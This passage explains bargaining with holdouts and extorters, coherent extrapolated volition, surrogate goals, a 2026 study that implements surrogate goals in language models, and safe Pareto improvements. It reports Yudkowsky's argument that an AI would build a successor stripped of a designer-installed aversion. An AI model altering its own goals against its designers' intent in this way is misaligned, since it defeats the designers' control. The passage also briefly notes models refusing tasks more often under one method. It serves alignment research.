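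Unanimity also makes it more likely that somebody holds out. If each party has a 1% chance of being a holdout who never yields, a deal among 100 parties has a 63% chance of including at least one.

A holdout can't demand as much if the others can go ahead without them. Suppose Ben and Carla could earn 7 units on their own, or 3.5 each. They would rather do that than accept 3 each from Anna, so she can't demand more than 5. Their alternative doesn't push her below her fair share, because they would rather have 4 each than 3.5.

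Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, prove that, under conditions close to Nash's own, a group's threat to leave affects the outcome only by ruling out deals that every member of the group could improve on by leaving. By contrast, the solution gives each party its individual disagreement payoff before dividing the rest.

For a single party's alternatives, the choice between these two treatments is less clear. Suppose Anna could get 3 units elsewhere instead of splitting 10 with Ben. She gets 6.5 if the 3 is treated as her disagreement payoff, but only 5 if it is treated as an alternative she may leave for, because nobody would give up 5 to get 3. Ray and Vohra cite experiments by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton that supported the smaller figure. Anna therefore gains if people believe she will get her alternative whenever talks stall, not just if she walks out.

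Ray and Vohra's threats to leave don't specify what happens to those left behind, so they don't cover threats of harm. *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* does include joint threats, which every possible set of players chooses before a settlement rule determines the outcome. Three parties can form 7 such sets, and ten can form 1,023. For games with transferable payoffs, two conditions single out one settlement rule, which is closely related to the Shapley value.

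### Punishing one target to impress the rest

A threat to one party can also be a message to others. Armstrong, in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, imagines an extorter with twenty targets. If one of them resists, the extorter can carry out the threat to show the other nineteen that it was serious. The extorter may even prefer this, since it then has to carry out only one punishment to get full compliance from everyone else.

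In the earlier button example, Anna stood to gain *G* = $1,000 if Ben yielded and to lose *C* = $500 if she carried out her threat. Let *R* be what she gains from other people if she punishes him. Her threat is then worth

$$pG-(1-p)(C-R)$$

where *p* is again the probability that he yields. If *R* is larger than *C*, this is positive even when *p* is zero. Suppose the sight of Ben's punishment would make each of the other nineteen targets 5 percentage points more likely to pay. That is worth $950 to her, so she gains $450 by punishing him, and no refusal on his part can deter her.

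If Ben is the only one with a policy of refusing, the policy then works against him. Anna would gain nothing by punishing someone who never yields if no one else were involved. But with others watching, she may want to punish him for never yielding, because this shows them that she carries out threats even when it seems pointless. Refusal protects people only when enough of them adopt it. If ten of the other nineteen were also known to refuse whatever she did, punishing Ben could influence only the remaining nine and would bring in $450, which is less than it costs.

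The incentives reverse when many extorters face one target, such as a government that refuses to pay ransoms, because other extorters can see how the target responds. With many of both, Armstrong expects several stable patterns and thinks it is hard to predict which will emerge. With one of each, as in the Cold War, he sees no real difference between extortion and blowing up a deal.

Armstrong calls the threat to wreck a deal "brinksmanship" and argues that an audience usually weakens it, because people offer fewer and worse partnerships to someone who has wrecked one to get better terms. Refusing unfair deals should therefore be easier than refusing extortion. This assumes that the audience can avoid the person making the threat. When a commenter asked about a dominant retailer that will buy only from suppliers with very low prices, Armstrong classed this with extortion, because small suppliers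 can't survive without the retailer.

### When extrapolated wishes do not cohere

Extrapolated selves can't leave to bargain with someone else either, because the AI would extrapolate everyone. Their disagreement point is whatever the AI does when their wishes fail to cohere.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that the procedure shouldn't force people's wishes to cohere, and that humankind may not want anything in the relevant sense. Where the future depends on decisions that people haven't made, the AI should leave their options open. If the extrapolation as a whole is too chaotic, the AI should suspend itself, call a programmer or shut down. The designers might let it first try extrapolating further or in a different order.

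Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account written mainly by Yudkowsky, recommends that the AI ignore issues on which people's wishes don't cohere. If nearly everyone wants to survive but they disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should keep them alive and let them choose the toppings. If nothing coheres, the designers have probably chosen a poor definition of what people want. The text also suggests tossing a coin when two people want different kinds of juice and only one kind can be brought.

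The disagreement point on any single question is usually whatever people would do without the AI's help, while for the procedure as a whole it is a shutdown. Neither text estimates how good or bad these outcomes would be for different people. Nobody seems to have published a model of strategic holdouts within the procedure, so any conclusion about their leverage is an inference from simpler cases.

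One such inference is that inaction favors some parties over others. Someone who is healthy and rich loses less from a shutdown than someone with a disease that only the AI could cure. If Anna and Ben would have 10 units to share with the AI's help, but 3 and −3 respectively without it, the Nash solution gives Anna 8 and Ben 2. Anna gets this advantage without making a threat or preparing a fallback.

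Yudkowsky was also ambivalent about vetoes in his 2004 essay. He made coherence easier to counter than to create, but worried that this would make it too hard to improve on the programmers' original rules. He suggested that a sufficiently strong majority might rewrite the procedure without having to compromise. A holdout might then be able to block a particular action but not a change to the rules that made blocking possible.

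Armstrong's argument about audiences probably applies only if the AI settles questions one at a time, because a holdout who wrecked an early agreement could then frighten people in later negotiations. If everyone bargains once over everything, there are no later negotiations to influence.

### A fixed default, a vote or a lottery

Designers could reduce a holdout's leverage by choosing a better default. If the AI gave Anna and Ben 5 units each whenever they failed to agree, neither would accept less, so neither could gain by holding out. A default of 4 units each would still help. If Anna demands 6, this default lowers Ben's acceptance limit from 5/6 to 1/2, but it also reduces the waste from each refusal from 10 units to 2, so the expected waste falls from about 1.67 units to 1. A fixed default would also stop people from competing through threats, provided that the AI prevented them from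 harming each other after a breakdown.

But somebody has to choose the default, and people can hold out over that too. A commenter on the Arbital page notes that some people would give equal weight to everyone alive, some would give it to everyone who has ever lived, and others would weight people by their present influence. The commenter adds that equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. If someone thinks it fair that he should own the world, Yudkowsky's answer is to ask what general policy that person would recommend if he couldn't mention his own name.

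Majority rule takes away an individual's veto. If two votes out of three are enough, Ben and Carla can ignore Anna's demand and take 6 units each. But Anna could make the same arrangement with Ben, leaving Carla with nothing. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Thomas Cederborg, 2025) considers an AI that must choose any option that would beat every other in a one-on-one vote. If a united 51% of people would mildly enjoy seeing the other 49% suffer, the AI makes the 49% suffer. In ordinary politics, a majority with such a weak preference would hold back to avoid a civil war, but a sufficiently powerful AI removes that risk.

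A lottery restores some protection against holdouts. In the parliamentary model that Arbital adopts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, delegates represent people's extrapolated wishes and negotiate as though a random draw will decide whose vote counts. In the three-party example, each party would have a one in three chance of taking all 12 units, or 4 on average. Ben and Carla would expect more from the draw than from Anna's offer of 3, so a holdout who only wants more units would have no leverage.

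If failing to agree leads to a lottery over whose wishes the AI carries out, someone who wants to hurt others would have a great deal of bargaining power. Cederborg pointed this out in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (coherent extrapolated volition). In his example, a few fanatics sincerely want the AI to torment all heretics. The heretics' delegates fear even a small chance of this, so they agree to a lesser punishment that may still be horrific. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a 2023 note. Suppose, he wrote, that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to everyone else, which is slightly worse than getting nothing. The 1% can therefore demand all the resources in return for doing no harm.

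Cederborg's fanatics aren't bluffing or bargaining, so they aren't strategic holdouts. Anna couldn't imitate them if the AI saw her real preferences. But she might still gain by coming to share their preferences before the AI examined anyone, for the same reason that she gains under an equilibrium fallback by learning to enjoy harming Ben.

One fix would let delegates vote only for changes that leave nobody worse off. Cederborg replies that with billions of people, everything the AI could do, including nothing, would make somebody worse off, so the delegates would have no options left. He suggests instead that the AI ignore a person's preference about someone else unless it reflects concern for the other person's well-being or the other person approves of the AI considering it. This would remove the fanatics' leverage, but not the leverage of someone who is indifferent to others and wants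 a larger share.

Adding up everyone's preferences instead of bargaining doesn't avoid the problem. To compare people, an AI might rescale their preferences so that each person's preferences vary by the same amount across all the options. Cederborg describes a man who regards one outcome as perfect and all others as equally worthless. Because he is indifferent among almost all the options, the rescaling magnifies the one difference he cares about to roughly $\sqrt{n}$ times the standard amount of variation, where *n* is the number of options. With enough options, his preference outweighs those of billions of ordinary people. He gains this influence because only one outcome satisfies him, and he doesn't have to refuse anything to get it.

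The part of Arbital's text that comes closest to dealing with strategic behaviour is a proposed safety check. After extrapolating everyone, the AI would extrapolate the people who contributed to the project and let them approve or reject the result. They couldn't ask for amendments, so they would have less room to bargain with their veto. The AI would also remove any concern about the check from everyone's extrapolated reasoning, so that the prospect of rejection didn't influence what people wanted.

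An AI could try the same with holdouts, extrapolating Anna as if it had never occurred to her to block a deal for better terms. But Ben's policy of refusing unfair terms is strategic too. If the AI deleted only Anna's strategy, it would be taking Ben's side in their dispute about what is fair. If it deleted both strategies, Ben would have to rely on the AI's own rule for dividing the units.

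## Surrogate goals and the deflection of threats

Ben's policies can make threats less profitable, but they can't guarantee that no threat will be carried out. Strict refusal has no effect on someone who has already committed herself, the acceptance rule has Ben deliberately refuse some of the time, and Anna may punish him to impress other people. In each case he suffers the harm. He could instead try to make the harm matter less by adopting a surrogate goal, an added goal that can be thwarted without his losing anything he values. He hopes that Anna will threaten this goal instead of the things he originally cared about.

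Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term a year later, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Both wrote for the Center, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky independently came up with a similar idea but rejected it.

### A harmless substitute

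Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, imagines someone who wants money but cares even more about staying alive. An extorter can therefore say "pay me or I'll kill you". To avoid this, the target comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. If *U* is the target's original utility function and *V* represents the aversion to the sphere, the new utility function is

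$$U' = U + V$$

If *V* has enough weight, the extorter can get the money by threatening to make the sphere. If the target refuses and the extorter follows through, the result is a platinum sphere, and the target is still alive.

Researchers used a more practical surrogate in experiments published in 2026. Suppose someone threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless its owner suspends a campaign. The owner adopts the goal of preventing people from burning their own money as a threat, and treats the burning of $100 as seriously as $100 of hostile advertising. The other person can now threaten to burn $100 instead, which would cost them the same amount to carry out but leave the business unharmed.

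The target still gives in as often as before. In the earlier button example, Anna could destroy Ben's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demanded $1,000. Suppose Ben yields 60% of the time and Anna always follows through when he refuses. He loses 0.6 × $1,000 + 0.4 × $10,000 = $4,600 on average. If she instead threatens to burn $500 of her own money, and he still yields 60% of the time, he loses 0.6 × $1,000 = $600 on average. Anna expects to gain 0.6 × $1,000 − 0.4 × $500 = $400 in both cases.

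So a surrogate goal doesn't remove the gain from extortion, and Baumann says it leaves this part of the problem unsolved. An extorter can still take Ben's money and become more powerful. But Ben avoids the $4,000 he expected to lose from threats that Anna carried out.

Ben will be tempted to avoid the other $600 too. Once Anna is only threatening to burn her own money, he could refuse every time and lose nothing he originally valued. But if she foresees this, she will go back to threatening him with the button. The arrangement works only if a threat to burn Anna's money influences Ben's choices as strongly as a threat to his own.

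### Choosing the goal

Baumann chose such a peculiar sphere so that the goal would protect Ben without diverting him from his other aims. Nature doesn't produce platinum spheres of that diameter, so Ben never has to do anything about them unless someone makes a threat. Adding a temperature or an irregular shape would make the goal even more specific. Baumann considers it more elegant to have a dormant goal that a threat activates. Ben would then dislike spheres that people make as a result of threats and be indifferent to all others.

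A dormant goal needs a way to detect threats, though, and to distinguish them from trade. Baumann expected this to be difficult, and the disagreements about baselines support his view. If Ben's detector classifies an ordinary price as a threat, he might pay people not to make spheres. If it misses a real threat to make the sphere, he won't respond, and the extorter has a reason to threaten his life instead.

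The surrogate goal also has to be separate from what Ben already values. If he chose preventing murders as his surrogate goal, Anna could threaten both goals at once by threatening to kill him. Even if the goals are unrelated, she might threaten both, because a bigger threat may be more likely to make him yield. Caring more about the sphere than about his life wouldn't prevent this. Baumann suggests that Ben's aversion should grow without limit as the sphere gets larger. Anna can then raise the stakes by making a bigger sphere rather than adding a death threat.

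### Making it believable

Anna chooses her threat according to what she believes Ben cares about, so he might consider pretending to hate the sphere. If she believed him, he could safely ignore her threats to make it. But if she saw through the pretence, she would threaten his life instead. The opposite mistake, where Ben's goals really have changed but she thinks he is bluffing, does less damage. She threatens his life, and he reacts as he would have before, because he still wants to live.

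Once Ben has a surrogate goal, he has a strong reason to hide it, because anyone who knows about the sphere can use it against him. Announcing the change is easier before he makes it. Baumann also hoped that advanced AI would make the problem easier, since one system might faithfully simulate another to check its goals, or developers could build in the surrogate goal from the start.

Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies a conflict between credibility and non-interference. People usually infer what someone values from what that person does. Ben looks both ways before crossing the road, so Anna has plenty of evidence that he wants to live. But if his surrogate goal of preventing platinum spheres never interferes with his life, she has no such evidence that he cares about it. Ben could spend money preventing spheres to convince her, but this would waste resources.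 If she could inspect his goals directly, he wouldn't have to.

### Neither helping nor hurting the threatener

Changing Ben's goals can also make threats more or less attractive. Death threats are illegal and sphere threats presumably aren't, so Anna might threaten him more often after he adopts the surrogate goal. Baumann calls such a change threatener-friendly. It is undesirable because extortion wastes resources overall and most people do better with less of it. A threatener-hostile change makes threats less attractive, but it leaves threateners worse off, which may give them a reason to punish people who adopt it. Baumann therefore wants a surrogate goal to be as close to neutral as possible.

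Neutrality is hard to maintain because the cost of making a sphere depends on circumstances and may differ between threateners. Better mining technology could make platinum cheap, or other industries could use up the supply. Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate that responds to circumstances in the same way as the original goal, or a rule that assigns a suitable surrogate goal to every situation. Burning money is a good choice in this respect. If Anna would have to spend $100 to hurt Ben, she can burn exactly $100 instead.

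Baumann recommends adopting a surrogate goal before any policy of refusal, because refusal may be punished. A commitment never to give in is threatener-hostile, so extortionists may want to deter Ben from making it. They can do this only by threatening what he cares about when he is deciding whether to commit. They will threaten his life unless he has already adopted the surrogate goal, in which case they can threaten to make the platinum sphere instead. Baumann admits that this isn't a decisive argument against refusal, which may still turn out to be valuable, but he would prefer that any punishment for never yielding target the surrogate goal.

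### Several targets and several surrogates

When a threat has several targets, their surrogate goals need to be coordinated. Suppose Ben's relatives also want him to stay alive, and each of them adopts an unrelated surrogate goal. Anna may then still prefer to threaten Ben's life, because that pressures the whole family, while threatening to make his sphere pressures only Ben.

They could all adopt the same sphere, but then each of them would be vulnerable to threats that used to concern only the others. Baumann's solution is a mapping from original goals to surrogate goals that preserves the distances between them, so the more similar two people's goals are, the more similar their surrogates would be. Everyone would have to use the same mapping, although any particular choice is arbitrary and they may be unable to communicate.

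Some of them might also gain by departing from it. A person with an unusual surrogate goal might receive fewer threats, while a person who shared one with powerful allies might benefit from their ability to prohibit threats against it. Baumann thinks we can't predict how this would work out without better understanding threats among many parties.

Baumann also describes a bolder version, in which the target comes to dislike an outcome that would be excellent by its original values. An extorter who carried out a threat would then benefit the target by those original values. This would be very hard to implement safely, since the target must not work against the excellent outcome when there is no threat. Baumann calls this version brittle.

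### Changing goals or following a policy

Baumann argues that an agent with an updateless policy can get the same result without changing its goals. The agent uses its original utility function *U* to judge each possible policy. If the best policy is to respond to threats to make a sphere as if it also cared about *V*, it does so.

Ben is then like the hitchhiker who has reached the city. When Anna threatens to burn $500, he gains nothing by paying her $1,000, because the fire wouldn't hurt him. He pays 60% of the time because, if she had expected anything else, she would have threatened to press the button. If he decided case by case, he would refuse, and she would know it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) treats a resolution to follow updateless decision theory as a commitment, and Ben still has to convince Anna that he has made it.

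Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, considered a similar device for a different purpose, avoiding outcomes worse than human extinction. An AI that contains a full description of human values also contains the information needed to find the worst possible outcome. A random error might reverse its goals, or an extorter might threaten it with that outcome. One apparent fix is to make the AI regard something meaningless as the worst thing that could happen. His example was a piece of paper with a particular long code written on it. An AI with reversed goals would then fill the universe with such paper, and an extorter would threaten to write the code.

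He concluded that this wouldn't work, because the AI's goals would not be stable under reflection. The AI would realize that the paper was only likely to exist because the AI hated it. It would then have a motive to build a successor without this aversion, so that nobody would have a reason to write the code. Removing the aversion would also remove the protection it provided.

Yudkowsky also suggested a possible repair. The designers could choose an event that nobody otherwise cares about but that would happen at least once without any threat. Removing the aversion would then no longer prevent the event, so the AI would have a reason to keep it. The aversion would also need a small enough weight that the AI spent only a little effort on it. Choosing such an event is the opposite of Baumann's advice to choose something that never occurs naturally, but an AI that regularly prevented such events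 would give observers evidence of its surrogate goal, which Baumann's sphere doesn't provide.

Baumann accepts that the problem exists and adds another version of it. An agent that has come to care about platinum spheres might adopt a further surrogate goal to protect them. He thinks it could avoid this by committing not to change its goals again, perhaps by valuing its present goals for their own sake. He doesn't know how best to implement such a commitment, since a complete ban on changes might also prevent useful ones.

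The updateless version avoids Yudkowsky's objection more directly. Ben still judges everything by *U* and doesn't hate the sphere, so he has no aversion to remove. Judged by *U*, he has no reason to give up a policy that protects his life. But this answer works only to the extent that he can keep to the policy, and the best policy still depends on his prior about how people like Anna will respond.

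### Concession equivalence

The Center's 2026 agenda makes this idea precise without assuming that the target's preferences change. A surrogate threat is a threat to cause an outcome that costs the threatener something but does no harm to the target's original goals. A policy is α-concession-equivalent if, for any demand, the target is equally likely to concede to

- a surrogate threat, and
- an equally credible threat against the original goals that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out.

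If α is 1, Anna has no reason to prefer one threat to the other. The researchers therefore call a policy simply "concession-equivalent" if α is very slightly greater than 1. Suppose Ben responds to a threat to burn $490 exactly as he would to a threat to press the $500 button, which makes α about 1.02. He still yields 60% of the time, so Anna expects 0.6 × $1,000 − 0.4 × $490 = $404, instead of $400 from threatening to press the button. By switching, she gains $4 and Ben avoids an expected loss of $4,000.

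This is why the agenda counts surrogate goals as an approximate safe Pareto improvement. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, no matter how they would have bargained without it. The argument assumes that Ben's other behaviour stays the same and that Anna's demands barely change, although lower stakes could change both.

Ben may need a larger α if Anna doubts him. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that he is pretending and will refuse every surrogate threat. She then expects him to yield only 54% of the time. To match the $400 she expects from the button, she can lose at most about $304 when he refuses. Ben would have to treat a threat to burn $304 as seriously as the $500 button, so α would be about 1.64. Her small doubt requires a large concession because it makes a refusal more likely, and she gets nothing from Ben when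 he refuses.

### What Ben doesn't know about Anna

Even if Anna believes him completely, Ben may not know which threat she would rather carry out. She might prefer to destroy his money because that would earn her a useful reputation, while burning her own would make her look foolish. Or she might much prefer to burn her own because she fears the police. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models what a target gains and loses when the threatener has private information of this kind.

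If Ben gives in, he pays Anna an amount *R*. If he refuses, she decides whether to carry out the threat, which would cost him *T*, an amount larger than *R*. Carrying it out gives her a payoff *θ* that only she knows. If this always had a net cost, she would never follow through, and he could ignore her. But *θ* may be positive because of the effect on her reputation. Ben therefore gives in if

$$R < P(\theta \ge 0)\,T$$

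Now suppose he has a fully credible surrogate goal. Anna's payoff is *θ<sub>O</sub>* if she carries out a threat against his original goals and *θ<sub>S</sub>* if she carries out one against the surrogate. She threatens the surrogate only if *θ<sub>S</sub>* is larger. If *p* is the probability that she carries out a threat, the surrogate goal saves Ben, on average,

$$p\,T\,P(\theta_S > \theta_O)$$

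However, whenever she prefers the surrogate threat, carrying it out is cheaper for her, and this improves her bargaining position. Baumann estimates the effect with the Nash bargaining solution. If a threat would cost Ben *T* and Anna *C*, and *k* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures its credibility, he pays her

$$R = \frac{k\,(T-C)}{2}$$

Each unit she saves on *C* therefore gets her up to half a unit more from Ben. His expected bargaining loss is

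$$\frac{k}{2}\,E\big[\max(\theta_S-\theta_O,\,0)\big]$$

In Baumann's example, both of Anna's payoffs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the surrogate threat is better for her by *μ* on average. Ben can choose *μ* by making the surrogate more or less threatener-friendly. The table applies Baumann's formulas to a fully credible threat (*k* = 1). The last column assumes that *p* × *T* is 10, for example because a threat has a 10% chance of reducing Ben's payoff by 100.

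| Average advantage of the surrogate threat (*μ*) | Chance that Anna uses it | Ben's bargaining loss | Ben's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 24% | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 | 4.72 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 | 8.19 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 | 8.33 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 2.00 | 7.98 |

A strictly neutral surrogate deflects threats only half the time. To deflect nearly all of them, Ben has to make the surrogate threat much more attractive to Anna, which gets him a worse deal when they bargain. If he knew her costs exactly, he could deflect every threat with a tiny concession. With these numbers, he does best with a *μ* of about 3. If *p* × *T* were 1 instead of 10, the same surrogate would leave him about half a unit worse off than having none.

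Baumann concludes that for some values no surrogate goal would be worthwhile, however friendly or hostile it is to threateners. In this example, a sufficiently unattractive surrogate always yields some gain, because Anna uses it only when it is slightly better for her, but the gain may be too small to justify the trouble. The case for surrogate goals is strongest when *T* is enormous, as with a threat to kill people. Baumann cares mainly about the qualitative pattern, and notes that his choice of disagreement point is debatable.

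### An experiment with language models

All of this assumes that someone can build an agent that treats a harmless event as seriously as a real threat but is otherwise unchanged. In April 2026, researchers published what they believe are the first experiments on this, using language models. They gave the models the surrogate goal of preventing threateners from burning their own money.

They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then reviewed them by hand and corrected most. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an overpriced listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn as much of the company's own money as the rumours would have cost the restaurant. Every scenario also includes a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. A model that gives in to the pointless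 threat isn't following the surrogate goal and may be giving in to every threat.

The researchers first had to make the models respond to ordinary threats in a useful way. Some models seemed inclined never to give in, which makes a surrogate goal trivial to implement, since they already treat all threats alike. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore told the models that giving in can be rational, and that they should always ignore threats that don't harm the user. They then compared four methods:

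- Prompting: a single set of instructions tells the model to treat burnt money like money spent on harming the user.
- Fine-tuning: further training on example responses teaches the model the desired behaviour.
- Three-step scaffolding: the model checks whether the text contains a surrogate threat, rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one of equal cost, and responds to the rewritten text in its usual way.
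- Scaffolding with a fine-tuned translator: the steps are the same, but a specially trained model does the rewriting.

They sampled 20 responses per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in. Their main measure compared how often the model gave in to the surrogate threat after the change with how often it had given in to the ordinary threat before. They squared this difference for each scenario and averaged the results. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points. Because they corrected for random variation in the samples, an estimate could be slightly negative when there was little or no real difference.

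Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, with three-step scaffolding a close second and simple prompting much worse. This ranking was consistent across the models. Fine-tuning and scaffolding left responses to ordinary threats essentially unchanged, with negative estimates of the difference, whereas prompting changed them considerably. Neither fine-tuning nor scaffolding made models more likely to give in to pointless threats, while prompting had inconsistent effects.

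The researchers tested for interference with other goals by writing 1,216 situations in which a model could prevent money from burning although nobody was making a threat. For example, a model might start campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. Scaffolding changed behaviour by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Prompting changed it by a little over 5 points when the model reasoned step by step before answering and by more than 10 when it didn't, while fine-tuning changed it by about 9. The researchers favour scaffolding overall because the method that best reproduced the responses to threats interfered more with other behaviour than scaffolding did.

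They also ran standard tests of general knowledge, mathematics and coding. Fine-tuning and scaffolding had little or no effect on the scores. Claude 3 Opus did much worse on some tests with simple prompting, mostly because it refused to answer more often, but GPT-4 didn't. The pattern was similar on tests of truthfulness and of the attitudes models express, where prompting caused most of the problems.

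These results show that the target's half of the arrangement is feasible, at least in simple cases, but they depend on models that are now well out of date. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which was already old when they published. They did this in April 2024, with 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. GPT-3.5 also refused to rewrite threats so often that they got usable scaffolding results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios. The experiments did not include a threatener who could choose between the two threats, so they provide no evidence on whether anyone would make the surrogate threat.

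The success of scaffolding supports Baumann's point about policies. Scaffolding rewrites the text that the underlying model responds to, which makes the overall behaviour close to concession-equivalent without making the model care about burnt money. Someone could check this by inspecting the three steps instead of working out the model's values, though they would also have to know that nobody would switch the steps off after a threat arrived.

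The researchers expect harder cases when threats have no obvious surrogate equivalent. For example, the target of a hostile advertising campaign might respond with its own advertisements, but that response has no clear counterpart when someone burns money instead. A threat might also affect a third party whom the surrogate threat would not.

A holdout's threat to walk away can raise a similar difficulty. In one example for the rewriting step, an author threatens to burn $500,000 unless a publisher adds $300,000 to the promotion budget, and the model turns this into a threat to leave the publisher. If the publisher refuses to give in to the surrogate threat, the author can burn the money and stay on the existing terms. Anna and Ben have no existing terms, so if Anna burned something of her own instead of walking away when Ben refused to give her 8 units, they would still have 10 units to divide,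 and she could hold out over those too.

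## Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is a special case of a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), which leaves no party worse off, however they would have bargained without it. An SPI mainly limits the damage when neither Anna nor Ben gives in. It doesn't stop Anna from holding out, and if Ben would have given in, she keeps everything she would have won.

### Why nobody has to predict the winner

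In the earlier game of Chicken, Anna and Ben each either insist on 8 of 10 units or yield, and they get nothing if both insist. They could avoid a clash by agreeing in advance to split the units evenly. But if each is confident that the other will yield, each expects 8 units and sees an even split as a loss of 3. Even if they have doubts, they may hide them, because admitting doubt would weaken their position.

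They could instead agree to change only what happens when both insist, so that they get something better than nothing. If Anna would have won 8 units without the agreement, she still wins them, and the same goes for Ben. They don't have to agree on which outcome would have happened, because the agreement leaves neither of them worse off in any case.

Changing the outcome of a clash can change how Anna and Ben play. If they split the units evenly whenever both insist, Anna gets 8 by insisting and 5 by yielding when Ben yields, and 5 by insisting and 2 by yielding when he insists. She would always insist, and so would Ben. They would end up with the even split that both had rejected, and whoever would have won 8 units would get 3 fewer. So an SPI has to improve the outcomes without changing the parties' strategic choices.

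Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, state this formally. Let $\Pi(\Gamma)$ be the outcome that would result from playing the original game $\Gamma$, and let $u$ give each party's true payoff. A modified game $\Gamma^s$ is an SPI on $\Gamma$ if

$$u(\Pi(\Gamma^s)) \ge u(\Pi(\Gamma))$$

for every party with certainty. It is a strict SPI if at least one party also has some chance of doing better. An ordinary Pareto improvement could compare average payoffs, but the parties would need to know how likely each outcome was. An SPI requires only a belief about how play in one game corresponds to play in the other.

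### Instructing representatives

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, each party delegates the game to a representative whose judgment it trusts more than its own. By default, it tells the representative to do as well as possible. The parties can also agree to restrict the representatives' options and give them different goals.

Their main example is the Demand Game. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each has a commission decide whether to raise a military and whether to demand the desert. Aliceland's payoff comes first in each cell.

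| | Military, demand | Military, refrain | No military, demand | No military, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Military, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Military, refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **No military, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **No military, refrain** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country does better with a military whatever the other country does, so by default both commissions raise one. They then play the game of Chicken in the top left quarter, where war results if both make demands. But nobody knows which equilibrium they will reach, if any.

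In the SPI, both parliaments tell their commissions not to raise a military and to treat two unarmed demands as if they were worth −3 to each country, although the true payoff is 1 each. The commissions now face the same choice as before, with the same payoffs in their instructions. If they would have gone to war, they instead each send a leader to demand the desert, which is harmless. If one country would have received 2 and the other 0, they still do.

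Suppose the commissions would have played the symmetric equilibrium, in which each demands the desert a quarter of the time. War then breaks out one time in 16, and each country's average payoff is 0.75. The SPI raises this average to 1, but the parliaments can tell that the SPI is safe without knowing these probabilities.

The arrangement works only if the commissions treat a harmless outcome as a disaster, much as Ben has to treat burnt money as seriously as a threat to his own. The later journal version of Oesterheld and Conitzer makes explicit that representatives have no conflicting incentives. A commission that cared about its country's true payoffs would demand the desert every time.

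Each country also has to protect itself in case the other raises a military anyway. It can tell its commission to play the modified game if the other country gives the same instruction, and otherwise to demand the desert with a military. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such conditional instructions can support any SPI in equilibrium, provided the original game guarantees each party at least what it could get if the others did their best to hurt it. Other equilibria may exist, so this doesn't settle whether the parties would choose to take part.

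### Two assumptions about play

To show that the Demand Game has an SPI, Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions. The first is that representatives never play a strictly dominated action (one that is worse than some other action whatever the other players do), and that removing such an action doesn't change how they play the rest of the game. Removing some actions can make others dominated, so the process is repeated until no dominated actions are left.

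The second assumption is that representatives play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if we can turn one into the other by renaming actions and replacing each party's payoff *v* with *mv* + *b*, where *m* is positive and each party can have its own *m* and *b*. Rescaling payoffs this way, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, gives nobody a reason to choose differently.

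Even together, the assumptions do not determine what the representatives will do. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the assumptions are consistent by imagining representatives who each own a book with one page for every possible structure. Each representative removes the dominated actions, finds the matching page and follows the recommendation there. The recommendations can be anything, including actions that lead to war.

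Either assumption can fail, though. As Schelling pointed out, people sometimes coordinate by using the names of actions or the history of a dispute, and these may differ between two games with the same payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest treating such context as additional information, separate from the game's actions and payoffs. The second assumption would then apply to these games only if the context carried over too, but they don't model this. The first assumption becomes implausible if representatives can make further commitments or play repeatedly, because a dominated action can then be worth choosing for its effect on others. Parties in a commitment race are trying to make such commitments, so they would have to agree on an SPI that covers the race itself, or stop racing once they had agreed.

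### Finding an SPI, and what safety costs

Some SPIs are easy to find. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, under the assumptions, both players defect, so an agreement to cooperate is an SPI. When several outcomes are possible, a single agreed outcome is safe only if it is at least as good for everyone as each of those outcomes. Researchers call such an agreement a simple SPI. Anna and Ben can't have one in Chicken, because the agreed outcome would have to give each of them at least 8 units.

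To find the other kind, the parties first remove the dominated actions. They then try to match each remaining action to an action in the full game, so that every outcome of the smaller game corresponds to one that is at least as good for everyone. In the Demand Game, they match each armed action to its unarmed version.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether such an SPI exists is NP-complete, even with two players. This means a proposed solution is easy to check, but no known method is fast for every large game. The difficulty depends mainly on the number of actions left after removing the dominated ones. If the players have *m* actions in total and *l* of them remain, the search takes on the order of $m^l$ steps. For the Demand Game, this is $8^4$, or 4,096.

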